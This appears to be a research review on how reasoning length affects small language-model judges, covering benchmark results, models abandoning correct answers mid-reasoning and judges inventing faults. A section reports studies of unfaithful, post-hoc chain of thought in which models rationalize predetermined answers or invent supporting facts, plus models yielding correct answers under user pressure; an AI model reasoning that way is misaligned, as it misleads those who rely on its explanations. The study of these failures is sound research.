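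The paper's main finding is that the effect of reasoning depends on the subject. One-word verdicts were more accurate than reasoned ones for 8 of the 13 judges on mathematics, while reasoned verdicts were more accurate for 8 of the 13 on general reasoning. Laddha and colleagues stress the example of Qwen3-4B on WinoGrande, where reasoning raised accuracy from 71.43% to 94.55%. They argue that a judge can check a number or symbol at a glance, while commonsense questions take more thought, so whether reasoning helps depends on the structure of the task, not on the judge's ability.

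### Does the subject explain the losses?

The paper's results on individual benchmarks support a different explanation. The table below averages these results by subject, weighting each benchmark equally, and orders the judges by their one-word accuracy on mathematics.

| Judge | Mathematics, one word | Change with reasoning | General, one word | Change with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 38.0% | +29.0 | 47.2% | +16.2 |
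| Qwen3-0.6B | 75.6% | +11.1 | 62.6% | +8.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 78.3% | +10.9 | 62.1% | +6.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 84.6% | +3.7 | 79.6% | −1.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 89.3% | +2.5 | 80.9% | +3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | −2.2 | 83.4% | −7.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 94.5% | −8.5 | 58.6% | +7.9 |
| Phi-4-mini | 95.6% | −0.5 | 83.4% | −0.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.6% | −2.1 | 86.4% | 0.0 |
| Phi-4 | 95.9% | −2.6 | 86.5% | −0.7 |
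| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.9% | −1.5 | 58.7% | +21.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 96.4% | −2.6 | 85.8% | +0.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 96.6% | −2.6 | 74.8% | +11.6 |

On mathematics, every judge that started below 90% accuracy improved with reasoning, and every judge that started above 94% got worse. On general reasoning, all six judges that started below 75% improved, while five of the seven that started higher got worse, one of them by only 0.03 points. As the balance of flips would suggest, much of the apparent difference between subjects may come from how accurate the judges were before they reasoned.

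The results on WinoGrande are similar. Reasoning raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 23 points but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's from 91.6% to 75.5%, the largest loss in the study. The task does not require step-by-step thought, since Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 both scored about 94% when they answered in one word. Reasoning seems to have helped Qwen3-4B recover from a failure that similar judges did not have.

The losses on mathematics are also concentrated in one benchmark. GSM-Plus, a set of 10,552 altered versions of grade-school word problems, accounts for about 90% of Phi-4's overall loss. Phi-4 lost 6.7 points on it, but only 0.9 on GSM8K, which contains the original problems, and 0.2 on MATH, which contains competition problems. The three largest Qwen3 judges lost between 4.4 and 6.2 points on GSM-Plus and at most 1.1 on MATH. If reasoning generally made judges worse at marking mathematics, these judges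 should have lost more on MATH.

GSM-Plus also weighs heavily in the overall scores. The paper describes these as plain averages over the eight benchmarks, but the figures match an average over cases, and 64% of the cases come from GSM-Plus and HellaSwag. If every benchmark counted equally, the one-word verdict would score higher than reasoning for 5 judges instead of 6. The judge that changes is Qwen2.5-3B, whose score reasoning would raise by 2.4 points instead of lowering by 0.8.

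According to the main text, the judges that do better with a one-word verdict gain 2 to 7 points from it on mathematics. The results in the appendix vary more. Qwen2.5-3B lost 10.5 points on GSM-Plus and 11.8 on MATH when it reasoned, while Phi-4-mini gained slightly from reasoning on both grade-school benchmarks.

### What the judges in *SLMJury* had to do

The labels in *SLMJury* depend only on the final answer, and the judge can see the reference. It therefore has to compare two numbers or expressions on mathematics, and two letters on the other benchmarks, which requires no common sense. The study shows what happens when a judge reasons about a comparison, but provides little evidence about judges that must work out for themselves whether an answer is right. Laddha and colleagues call judging without a reference a distinct and harder task.

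The two prompts are more alike than the main text suggests. Both versions in the appendix include the instruction to look only at the final answer, so that instruction cannot explain the gap. The remaining difference is that the judge must reply with a single word under one prompt, and with an explanation followed by a verdict in a set format under the other.

The judge's reference is a worked solution in mathematics but only the answer in science and general reasoning. A judge that reasons about a mathematics problem can therefore be distracted by irrelevant differences between that solution and the one in the response. The paper's error analysis attributes errors to a related distraction, in which the judge follows the response's argument.

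Some of the labels may also be wrong. On HellaSwag, the six strongest judges all scored between 79.2% and 79.7% with reasoning. It would be odd for judges from two model families to fail a fifth of these letter comparisons at almost exactly the same rate. Wrong labels or ambiguous responses would better explain the similar scores. The paper is inconsistent about whether its software takes the first or the last option letter in a response as the chosen answer. Taking the first would misread a response that discusses option A before settling on C.

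If faulty labels do set this ceiling, they also affect the comparison between the two budgets. HellaSwag supplies almost a third of the cases, so the best judges, at 89.5% overall, may already be close to the highest score the labels allow. Reasoning could then lower their accuracy but hardly raise it.

The study tested only two budgets, so it cannot show whether 200 tokens of reasoning would have been better than 5,000. Of the 13 judges, only the five Qwen3 models used a built-in reasoning mode, while the other eight wrote an ordinary explanation before the verdict. That difference may matter, because two versions of Phi-4 that Microsoft trained to reason scored 88.2% and 88.8%, compared with 87.2% for the standard Phi-4 when it wrote an explanation first. Both still scored lower than the standard Phi-4 did when it gave a one-word verdict.

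### Mathematics without a reference answer

When judges have no reference, reasoning helps most in mathematics. *Reasoning Is Not Free* tested Qwen3 judges with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on RewardBench and two harder sets, JudgeBench and RewardBench 2. The judges picked the better of two responses, with and without reasoning, at the same temperature. The prompts were almost identical, except that they asked for "an explanation" with reasoning and a "short explanation" without it. The judges therefore wrote a few sentences before their verdicts even with reasoning turned off, so this experiment compares long reasoning with brief reasoning.

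Reasoning improved accuracy most, relative to the extra computation it used, in mathematics and code, which make up 1,777 of the pairs. The gains were small on safety (1,190 pairs) and knowledge (308 college-level multiple-choice questions), and in some cases reasoning lowered accuracy. Jayarao and colleagues also found that their two smaller judges gained almost nothing on safety.

The paper also looks at individual cases, in which reasoning helped when the judge had to check intermediate steps and made no difference when the better response was obvious. It made verdicts worse when the judge widened the evaluation to include irrelevant considerations. These are selected examples, so they show that such failures happen but not how often.

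On three other sets of preference pairs, Qwen3-4B used 3.4 to 11.2 times as many tokens with reasoning as without. This increase is the paper's reason for training a router to decide when a judge should reason. Jayarao and colleagues report smaller ratios in the RewardBench experiment because they also count the computation used to read the prompt, which is the same in both modes.

Benchmark averages depend heavily on the share of mathematics and code questions, which make up 48% of RewardBench, 26% of JudgeBench and 10% of RewardBench 2. The same judge could therefore appear to gain a lot from reasoning on RewardBench and little on RewardBench 2, even if it handles each kind of question the same way on both.

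All three studies tested Qwen3-4B, and its results on mathematics seem to contradict each other. Reasoning raised its accuracy by 15 to 19 points on RewardBench's mathematics and code but lowered it by 2.6 points on the mathematics in *SLMJury*. The most likely reason is that *SLMJury* gives the judge a reference answer and RewardBench doesn't. Reasoning lets a judge solve the problem or check the solution line by line, which it has to do only when it has no reference answer.

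The RewardBench experiment supports this explanation, because a reference answer without reasoning gave Qwen3-4B nearly half of the gain that reasoning did. But the two tasks also differ in other ways. The judge chooses between two responses in RewardBench and gives a verdict on one in *SLMJury*, and Qwen3-4B started at about 77% on the first and 97% on the second. None of the three studies tests the explanation directly by having the same judge mark the same answers with and without a reference, and with and without reasoning.

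### Larger judges

These results come from small models, and Laddha and colleagues left out proprietary judges because of cost and reproducibility. Among these models, larger judges had less to gain from reasoning. *Reasoning Is Not Free* finds that the benefit of picking the better mode for each case is smaller for larger judges, because they are already more accurate without long reasoning. In *SLMJury*, reasoning went from raising the Qwen3 judges' accuracy to lowering it somewhere between 4 and 8 billion parameters.

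Extending these trends to the frontier models of 2026 would be a mistake. A stronger judge may also be better at keeping its right verdicts, and even a very capable one will get many verdicts wrong at first if the cases are hard enough.

The table below gives the main results, with changes in percentage points.

| Study | Judge | Task | Change with reasoning | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayarao and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B | RewardBench, average of four categories | +10.1 | 2,985 pairs, in both orders |
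| Jayarao and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | Same | +10.3 | Same |
| Jayarao and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Same | +10.5 | Same |
| Jayarao and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | RewardBench in 23 languages | +8.9 | A random fifth of the set |
| Laddha and colleagues | Phi-4 | Eight benchmarks, with reference | −2.4 | 64,824 solutions |
| Laddha and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | Same | −1.6 | Same |
| Laddha and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Same | +0.3 | Same |
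| Laddha and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Same | +9.2 | Same |
| Laddha and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Three mathematics benchmarks, equal weight | −2.6 | 33,742 solutions |
| Laddha and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | WinoGrande | +23.1 | 2,534 solutions |
| Laddha and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | WinoGrande | −16.1 | 2,534 solutions |
| *Reasoning Is Not Free* | Qwen3-1.7B, 4B and 8B | Mathematics and code, no reference | Clear gains | 1,777 pairs |
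| *Reasoning Is Not Free* | Qwen3-1.7B, 4B and 8B | Safety and knowledge, no reference | Small gains, some losses | 1,498 pairs |

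## Abandoning a correct first verdict

Only a record of a judge's provisional verdicts can show whether it abandoned a correct verdict or never reached one. Nearly all such records come from models solving problems rather than from judges.

### Reading out a provisional verdict

To get a provisional verdict partway through a judge's reasoning, a researcher copies the trace so far and adds the marker that ends the reasoning, followed by the opening words of a verdict, such as "The better response is". The judge completes the verdict, and the original trace continues unaffected. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) does this before any reasoning and after every step, and credits the idea to earlier work by Lanham and colleagues.

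This procedure forces the model to answer before it has finished reasoning. A solver halfway through a calculation may have no answer yet, and a nonsensical reply will often reveal that. But a judge choosing between two verdicts will nearly always give a valid one, so a slight leaning can look like a decision. Recording the probability the judge gives each verdict would help to tell a leaning from a decision.

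A forced answer might also just repeat whatever the model wrote last. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) tested this by editing the reasoning before asking for an answer. Reasoning still helped after the researchers removed every sentence that declared an answer. When they swapped in the words of a wrong answer, the model adopted that answer only 6% to 8% of the time.

Caldarella and colleagues cut each trace at every line break and prompted for an answer by adding a sentence that began "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem". They then tried a second wording, other random seeds and another model for extracting the answers. Changing the wording had the largest effect on where the first correct answer appeared, though the results still agreed closely.

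Some methods avoid forcing an answer. *Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses the candidate answers that a model writes down as it reasons, and checks whether the reflection after each one leads towards or away from the right answer. In a judge's trace, a remark that response A looks stronger could serve as a candidate answer, but this method would miss any verdict the judge did not write down.

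Other researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the answer from the model's internal activations. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), a probe did no better than chance sixteen tokens before the model first wrote its final answer in the conclusion, but scored 0.857 one token before. A successful probe may therefore have detected only the next word rather than a decision. The paper reports another model and task where this explanation fails.

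### A small loss, concentrated in a few problems

The most careful measurements come from Zhou, Rong and Lin, who studied models solving mathematics problems, not judging. Their main model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, worked on competition problems with a limit of 4,096 tokens, and they forced it to give an answer every 512 tokens.

Continuing from a correct answer lowered this model's accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 5.2). At 348 of the 379 points tested, all four continuations ended with the correct answer. Two or more continuations lost the correct answer at only 13 points, and all four lost it at 3 of those.

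The losses were concentrated in a few problems. In a larger experiment, the model attempted each of 367 problems eight times, producing 2,936 traces. In 100 of them (3.4%), the model had a correct answer at some check within the first 2,048 tokens but a wrong one at the end. Ten problems produced 40% of these traces. Five problems went wrong in this way in at least five of their eight attempts, whereas none would be expected to if all problems carried the same risk.

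The model more often reached a correct answer late than abandoned one it had found earlier. In 249 of the same traces, it had no correct answer at any early check but finished with one. The researchers calculate that even stopping every trace at the ideal point would have raised accuracy by only about two points.

Some of the losses may not be final. When Zhou, Rong and Lin restarted 12 traces that had lost a correct answer, 85 of the 96 continuations hit the token limit and needed a forced final answer. Many of the wrong answers therefore came from a model that was still reasoning when it hit the limit. Raising the limit to 16,384 tokens cut the share of traces that hit it from 44% to 11%, but did not remove the problem. The share that lost an early correct answer went from 2.5% to 3.3%, a difference small enough to be chance.

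The rate was similar in the other five models tested, the largest with 8 billion parameters. It was also similar on a harder benchmark, where the main model solved fewer than half of the problems. Temporary losses were more common. In about one trace in ten, the answer changed from correct to wrong between two checks, but most of these traces were correct again by the end.

### An inserted false correction

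Zhou, Rong and Lin also tried to make the model abandon a correct answer. At 90 of the 379 points, they inserted a sentence in which the model appeared to notice an error and named a specific wrong answer as the correct one. When they forced the model to answer immediately afterwards, it gave the right answer 32% of the time and the inserted wrong answer 64% of the time. When they let it continue reasoning, it ended with the right answer 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the insertion.

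A vaguer sentence calling the answer wrong without suggesting another had little effect even on the immediate answer. The model seems to have repeated the suggested answer when it had to reply at once and corrected it when it could rework the problem. A single wrong immediate answer is therefore weak evidence that a model has abandoned its earlier answer, particularly when an alternative has just appeared in the trace.

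### Falling curves, improving answers

Graphs of accuracy against reasoning length make the harm look much greater than this, but in these experiments the selection effect explains the decline. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, accuracy among unfinished traces fell by 8.3 points in the main model and by 4.4 points in a 7-billion-parameter model. Yet the traces still running at 4,096 tokens had become more accurate since 2,048, by 8.5 and 20.0 points respectively.

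Zhou, Rong and Lin repeated the analysis with other models, benchmarks and limits. The traces still running improved in every case, although the improvement with the 16,384-token limit could have been due to chance. The curve did not fall for Qwen3.5-2B, the newest model tested.

They found a similar pattern when they sorted traces by length without forcing the model to answer partway through. The main model's accuracy fell by 9.1 points for every additional 512 tokens, but by only 2.4 points among traces that had ended on their own. The groups with the longest traces contained many that had run out of tokens.

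### Much higher rates in *Thinking Past the Answer*

Caldarella and colleagues also studied models that solve problems, and found far more harm. Across their five image models and six benchmarks, an average of 10.1% of traces contained a correct provisional answer but ended with a wrong one. The rate ranged from 3.9% for DualMind-VLM on questions about diagrams to 23.3% for R1-VL on visual mathematics. Two text-only models had rates of 20% to 33%.

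| Study | Model | Task | Answer forced | Correct earlier, wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou, Rong and Lin | DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5B | MATH-500 | Every 512 tokens | 3.4% |
| Zhou, Rong and Lin | DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | MATH-500, hardest levels | Every 512 tokens | 3.4% |
| Zhou, Rong and Lin | Qwen3.5-2B | MATH-500 | Every 512 tokens | 1.9% |
| Zhou, Rong and Lin | DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5B | OlympiadBench | Every 512 tokens | 3.8% |
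| Caldarella and colleagues | Five image models | Six image benchmarks, average | Every line break | 10.1% |
| Caldarella and colleagues | Qwen3 | GPQA (science, multiple choice) | Every line break | 22.1% |
| Caldarella and colleagues | InternS1 | GPQA | Every line break | 20.3% |
| Caldarella and colleagues | Qwen3 and InternS1 | AIME 2025 (contest mathematics) | Every line break | 33.3% each |

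The spacing of the checks probably explains part of the gap. Qwen3's traces on AIME had 373 steps on average, so Caldarella and colleagues had hundreds of chances to catch a briefly held correct answer, while Zhou, Rong and Lin had at most four in the first 2,048 tokens. In the latter's data, checking every 1,024 tokens instead of every 512 would have cut the 7-billion-parameter model's lost answers from 9 to 3. Counting only answers that were correct at two checks in a row also reduced the number to 3. Caldarella and colleagues have no such requirement, and they include answers that were right before any reasoning.

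The tasks also differ in that a model can read an image correctly at first and misread it later, which cannot happen with a text problem. Caldarella and colleagues asked another model to classify the error in 4,842 harmful cases involving images. Most were misread images or faulty logic, and calculation errors were never the largest group. In one case, a model correctly answered that krill would decline if gulls disappeared, then switched its answer to herring, although it explained that herring would increase.

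Difficulty alone does not seem to explain the gap, because Zhou, Rong and Lin's rate hardly rose on the harder benchmark. On an earlier AIME contest, they found no lost answers in 120 traces, but only 12 of those traces had an early correct answer to lose. The AIME 2025 figures are also based on just 30 problems. Neither team has applied the other's spacing to its own traces, which would be the simplest way to measure how much of the disagreement comes from the method.

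In *Thinking Past the Answer*, the chance that a model is still correct falls to about 20% roughly 100 steps after it first reaches a correct answer. This figure must come from a small number of unusually long traces, because the average trace had 17 steps. In the image experiments, 66.5% of traces ended with a correct answer and another 10.1% reached one but ended with a wrong answer, so about 87% of the traces that ever reached a correct answer also ended with one.

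### Are judges more likely to abandon a correct verdict?

Judges are plausibly more likely than solvers to abandon a correct answer. If a solver doubts its correct answer of 85, it goes wrong only if it settles on a different number, and recalculating will usually lead back to 85. A judge can go wrong just by switching from "correct" to "incorrect". When it is comparing two essays for clarity, it also has nothing to recalculate, so it may never find the evidence that its doubt was mistaken.

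The first half of this argument is weaker than it looks, because reversing a verdict can also correct a wrong one. Suppose a judge is right in 80 of 100 cases, and further reasoning reverses 10% of its verdicts, whether they are right or wrong. It loses 8 right verdicts and gains 2, a net loss of 6. A solver that starts with 80 right answers out of 100 and changes 10% of its answers at random also loses 8. But randomly changing a wrong number will almost never produce the right one, so the solver's net loss is close to 8, slightly worse than the judge's.

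Harmful overthinking was less than half as common on multiple-choice questions as on free-form ones, which also counts against the argument, though the free-form questions may have been harder. Judges would be at greater risk only if they changed right verdicts more often than solvers change right answers, or were worse at correcting wrong ones.

The second half of the argument, about checking, is stronger, but it applies only to some judging tasks. A judge marking a sum can add the numbers again, much as the solver did after the false correction. A judge of style has no comparable check, though its first impression may be no better grounded than its later doubts. *RiskCueBench* (2026) offers some evidence from a similarly hard-to-check task, predicting danger from the early part of a video. Predictions that involved self-correction were 15 to 26 points less accurate, and in some cases the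 model replaced a correct first judgment with speculation. But models may correct themselves more on difficult videos, so the gap does not show that the corrections caused the errors.

There appears to be no published count of harmful and helpful flips within a judge's own trace, which is the main gap in the evidence. The closest work, *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), studies judges that can use tools to gather evidence, and compares each judge's verdict in a plain run with its verdict in a separate run that contains a biasing cue. It sorts harmful flips by whether the judge asserted something its own observations did not support, skipped a decisive check, or reversed its verdict without justification. It also examines helpful flips and attributes some to luck. These categories would also suit flips within a trace, but the flips in this study show the effect of a cue, not of longer reasoning.

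*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) counts flips across about 100,000 altered prompts. The odds of a flip were 1.54 times as high for right verdicts as for wrong ones. The paper attributes this difference largely to its design, since most of the alterations could flip only a right verdict, so the ratio alone doesn't show that right verdicts are more fragile. A count of flips within reasoning traces would need to give wrong verdicts the same chance to change as right ones.

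### Does the trace cause the flip?

A trace that ends in a wrong verdict usually contains an argument for that verdict, but the argument may not have caused it. The judge may have reached the verdict before it began to write, in which case a shorter trace would save tokens but would not prevent the error.

Reasoning clearly affects judges' verdicts on average. When Jayarao and colleagues turned it on for their largest judge, accuracy on difficult chat rose by nearly 19 points, which could not have happened if the traces only justified verdicts the judge would have given anyway. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* also reports that judges, including many strong ones, became less consistent even on easy comparisons when the prompt forbade explanations. But these average effects do not show what caused any particular harmful flip.

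Experiments that edit reasoning traces come closer to an answer, though so far they have studied models solving problems, not judging answers. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) finds that failed attempts bias the reasoning that follows them, and that removing them substantially improves accuracy. In all ten models tested, the share of failed steps also predicted errors better than trace length did. If judges work the same way, a mistaken objection could keep influencing the verdict after the judge has moved on.

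The start of a trace also has a lasting influence. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) reports that when the first step points to a wrong answer, the final answer is usually wrong too. In *The First Impression Problem* (2025), models formed a rough guess before they reasoned, and reflected for longer when their reasoning contradicted it. When the researchers used training to change the guess, models overthought more if it was wrong and less if it was accurate. A judge could therefore reach a sound verdict and keep questioning it because it conflicts with a wrong initial guess.

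Other work on solvers finds that a model sometimes has its answer before it starts reasoning. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), probes could predict the final answer from activations recorded before the trace began. When the researchers altered those activations, the model changed its answer and sometimes invented facts to support the new one. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) also uses probes before the trace begins, to predict whether a model will justify an answer suggested by a hint.

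*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that frontier models of the time produced reasoning that appears to justify an existing bias, and finds that the bias is partly present before the reasoning starts. It also considers another explanation, that different wordings of a question lead the model to recall different facts. *Why2Speak* (2026), however, probed a model at four points in its reasoning about whether to act or abstain, and found that the decision formed late.

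Researchers have also used probes on judges, but mostly to study the moment of the verdict. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), activations recorded before the verdict predicted whether four judges would change it when the two responses swapped places, though the paper does not claim that those activations cause the change. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) shows that editing a judge's activations can reverse its verdict. Its probes also picked the better response more often than the judges did, by a wide margin on some benchmarks but barely on JudgeBench. Neither paper shows whether a judge had already decided before it wrote a long trace.

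A judge's written evidence does not always determine its verdict. In one experiment in *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), judges listed the evidence for and against each claim before ruling on it. Some claims had conflicting evidence, and the judges were allowed to say so. GPT-5.6 Terra took a side on 27 of these claims, though its own list included evidence for the other side on 18 of those 27. Claude Sonnet 5 took a side on 33, and had listed evidence for the other side on 23 of them.

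A solver can also abandon an answer after its trace has ended. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) had users repeatedly challenge a Qwen3 model's correct answers. On three of the question sets, when the model first gave in, its trace had still reached the right answer about half the time. The model that checked the traces read at most 6,000 characters of each, so it could have missed a late change of answer. If the finding holds for judges, anyone who reads only the trace will miss some harmful flips.

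*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) proposes a test for judges in which the researcher keeps the texts the same and changes a cue that carries no evidence about their quality. If the verdict or the explanation changes, something other than the texts has influenced it.

A researcher could test the cause of a harmful flip more directly by taking a trace that lost a correct verdict, removing the mistaken objection, and letting the judge continue from there several times. As a control, they would remove a harmless passage of similar length from another copy. If the right verdict returned more often without the objection than without the harmless passage, the objection helped cause the flip. If both copies still ended in the wrong verdict, something else would have caused it, perhaps a decision the judge had made before it started to reason.

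## Finding faults in correct answers

A judge invents a fault when it rejects a correct answer for an error the answer does not contain. It also does so when it treats a real but irrelevant shortcoming as decisive, for example by failing a correct sum because the working is untidy. An invented fault leads to a false rejection in pointwise judging, and can make the judge prefer the worse response in pairwise judging.

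### Strict judges and wrong labels

A strict judge takes off points for flaws that are real and relevant but minor, such as a missing comma in an accurate translation. If the judge instead reports a mistranslated verb when the verb is right, it has invented a fault.

Sometimes a judge's correct verdict is marked wrong because the benchmark is faulty. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, reviewed BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks with automatic tests that check whether a program is correct. Their review, which relied mostly on language models, flagged 243 instances of tests so weak that a trivial program could pass. A judge that correctly rejected such a program would be scored as wrong. Other tests failed correct programs. One task asked for a series covering a range of dates, including both ends, so 1 to 10 January should give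 ten entries, but the test required nine.

A judge can also apply a different standard from the benchmark's. In a pilot on mathematics problems, one solution reached the right number but assumed without proof that a particular sequence was the extreme case. That gap should count against the solution if the judge is grading the proof, but not if it is asked only whether the final answer is right. Elasky and colleagues left such problems out of their main experiments because the final answer and the reasoning could deserve different verdicts.

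### Slips while checking

The main experiments use two tasks with more reliable labels. One consists of 976 programming-contest problems, where a program must pass hidden tests, and the other of 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, where an answer must match in every cell. These criteria leave little room for strictness. A stronger model wrote each answer, and a weaker one judged whether it was correct without seeing a reference answer. In some conditions the judge also read the stronger model's defence of its answer, or an assessment by a critic, a second copy of the stronger model that could agree or disagree with the answer.

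The study shows how judges reason their way to rejecting correct answers, but not whether less reasoning would have prevented this, because the team did not vary how long the judges reasoned.

In one case, a Qwen3.5 judge with 35 billion parameters examined a correct program that used −1 to mean "no previous item". The judge claimed that the program would write to position −1 of a list, which in Python is the last position, and so corrupt the data. But the preceding line checks for −1 and skips the write in that case. The judge then traced the program twice on the same example and got two different outputs, both wrong. It rejected the program even though both the author and the critic had correctly described how it worked.

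Critics made similar slips. One critic traced a correct program but skipped a line that lowers a counter after each round, and concluded that the program would print −1 instead of 3. When the author pointed out the missing line, the critic repeated the trace. Another critic worked out the right rule for a puzzle and predicted a row identical to the one in the answer. It then misread a 6 in that row as a 7, a colour that never appears in the puzzle, and stood by its objection after the author quoted the row again.

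Checking a program by reading it is risky because the model has to track the value of every variable from line to line, and one omission can lead it to report a detailed failure that doesn't exist. Critics rejected 4% to 16% of the correct programs but only 1% to 3% of the correct puzzle answers, and the paper calls all of these rejections fabricated objections. A language model reviewed the transcripts for the paper and attributed 65% to 85% of the rejections of correct programs to invented traces, but no person checked its labels. An independent critic may reject correct answers more often, since a copy of the model that wrote an answer is probably inclined to agree with it.

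### Judging by the wrong rule

A judge can also check an answer carefully against a rule that is slightly wrong. Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. If the answer comes without an explanation, the judge has to work out the rule on its own. If its rule fits most of the examples but is wrong, a correct answer will look like a mistake.

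When Claude Opus 4.5 saw only the answer, it rejected about 35% of the correct answers. These false rejections made up 21% of all cases. The table shows this share for each judge.

| Judge | Task | Answer only | With the author's defence | With a critic's first assessment | With a full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 21.0% | 2.5% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 10.8% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
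| Qwen3-4B | Programs | 13.8% | 10.3% | 11.4% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 4.7% | 3.5% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 3.7% | 4.6% | 3.2% | 3.4% |

On the puzzles, reading the author's defence removed most false rejections, but it also led both judges to accept more wrong answers. The defence includes a rule, and testing a proposed rule against the examples is easier than discovering one. On the programs, the defence helped much less, probably because the problem statement already says what a correct program must do. A judge of programs is more likely to make mistakes when tracing the code, which it still has to do after reading a defence.

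Elasky and colleagues suggest that Opus 4.5, which solved 29% of the puzzles by itself, tended to disagree with answers to puzzles it could not solve. But Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% and falsely rejected about half as many answers, so difficulty alone cannot explain the rejections. A judge may accept an answer if it cannot find the puzzle's rule, but finding a wrong rule gives it a reason to reject the answer.

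### Widening the criteria

The case analysis in *Reasoning Is Not Free* describes judges that reason correctly about things the task did not ask for. The longer such a judge reasons, the more extra criteria it can apply, and almost any answer will fail one of them.

Suppose a user asks for a command that deletes empty folders. Response A gives a correct one-line command. Response B gives a longer command with an explanation, but the command also deletes folders that contain hidden files. A judge that checks only whether each command does what the user asked will pick A. If it keeps reasoning, it may also check whether A explains the command, works on other operating systems, or warns that deletion is permanent. The user asked for none of these, but A fails every check, so the judge may choose B, whose command destroys files.

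Each added consideration seems reasonable, so this kind of invented fault is harder to spot than a false trace. A reader can run the program to test a claim that it prints −1, but has to check the original request to see that a missing explanation should not have counted against the answer.

Judges can reject correct answers even without long reasoning. Laddha and colleagues examined the errors their three best judges made when giving one-word verdicts. On competition mathematics, the judges sometimes rejected correct solutions that used uncommon notation or an unusual method, although the prompt told them to look only at the final answer. On the commonsense benchmarks, they rejected correct answers when they misread how the right answer depended on its context.

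### Asking the judge to find errors

Judges are often prompted to find faults, and models' tendency to supply them was known before long reasoning became common in judges. Elasky and colleagues cite OpenAI's CriticGPT paper, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), among the evidence that model-written critiques help people find real flaws but that critics also hallucinate problems.

In their own prompt for judging programs, the researchers told the judge to trace an example itself and to treat the author's defence as biased. To prevent hasty rejections, they also required it to name an input on which the program failed and told it to lean towards "correct" when in doubt. To see what these instructions did, they sampled answers that both other models considered correct and that the Qwen3.5-35B judge had accepted in one run but rejected in another with the full debate. The judge tended to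 make up its own counterexamples, often making arithmetic errors. The requirement to name a failing input seems to have led it to invent them.

The team then removed all four instructions and measured the effect with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge recognises correct and incorrect answers:

$$F = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2a}{2a+e} + \frac{2r}{2r+e}\right)$$

Here $a$ is the share of cases in which the judge accepts a correct answer, $r$ the share in which it rejects a wrong one, and $e$ the share in which it errs. The simpler prompt raised $F$ from 0.66 to 0.75 when the judge saw only the answer, but made almost no difference when the judge also saw a critic's assessment.

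According to the paper, the original instructions pushed the judge to reject correct answers. That can explain only part of the gain. With the original prompt, $a$ was about 69%, $r$ about 9% and $e$ about 22%, and false rejections accounted for less than 5 of those 22 points. If the simpler prompt had removed every false rejection and changed nothing else, $F$ would have reached about 0.71. The judge must therefore also have caught more wrong answers, perhaps because it was no longer told to lean towards "correct".

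The simpler prompt does not help every judge. It made little difference to a larger Qwen3.5 judge with 122 billion parameters, and it lowered gpt-oss-20B's score by 2 to 7 points in every condition. Some of that loss came from formatting, since the share of readable verdicts in full debates fell from over 99% to 87%.

### A strict persona

Laddha and colleagues tested the effect of a sceptical instruction more directly. They gave five of their judges one of six personas in the system prompt, including a strict one and a lenient one with instructions to give partial credit and forgive minor errors. As in their other experiments, the judges could see a reference answer. The table shows the change in each judge's accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same judge without a persona.

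| Judge | Strict, one-word verdict | Strict, with reasoning | Lenient, one-word verdict | Lenient, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | −1.4 | −11.9 | −1.3 | −1.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.1 | −5.4 | −10.2 | −2.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | +1.5 | −0.1 | +2.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Phi-4 | +0.3 | +0.1 | −0.2 | −1.3 |

With reasoning, the strict persona cut Phi-4-mini's accuracy from 87.61% to 75.70%, adding about 7,700 wrong verdicts. *SLMJury* attributes the loss to false rejections, because the judge began to second-guess correct verdicts. But it reports only accuracy for the personas and counts unreadable verdicts as errors, so these could account for some of the loss.

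The strict persona did little harm to one-word verdicts. A judge told to be strict can search for faults when it has up to 8,192 tokens, but not when it must answer at once. Llama-3.1-8B shows the same difference on a smaller scale. Under the lenient persona, however, reasoning first limited its loss to 2 points. It lost 10 points when it answered in one word, apparently because it accepted any reasonable attempt.

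Laddha and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning can make a judge more sensitive to personas. With reasoning, the gap between a judge's best and worst persona grew for Phi-4, Phi-4-mini and Qwen3-14B but shrank for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. The evidence is stronger for a narrower claim, that a strict instruction harms some judges' verdicts more when they reason.

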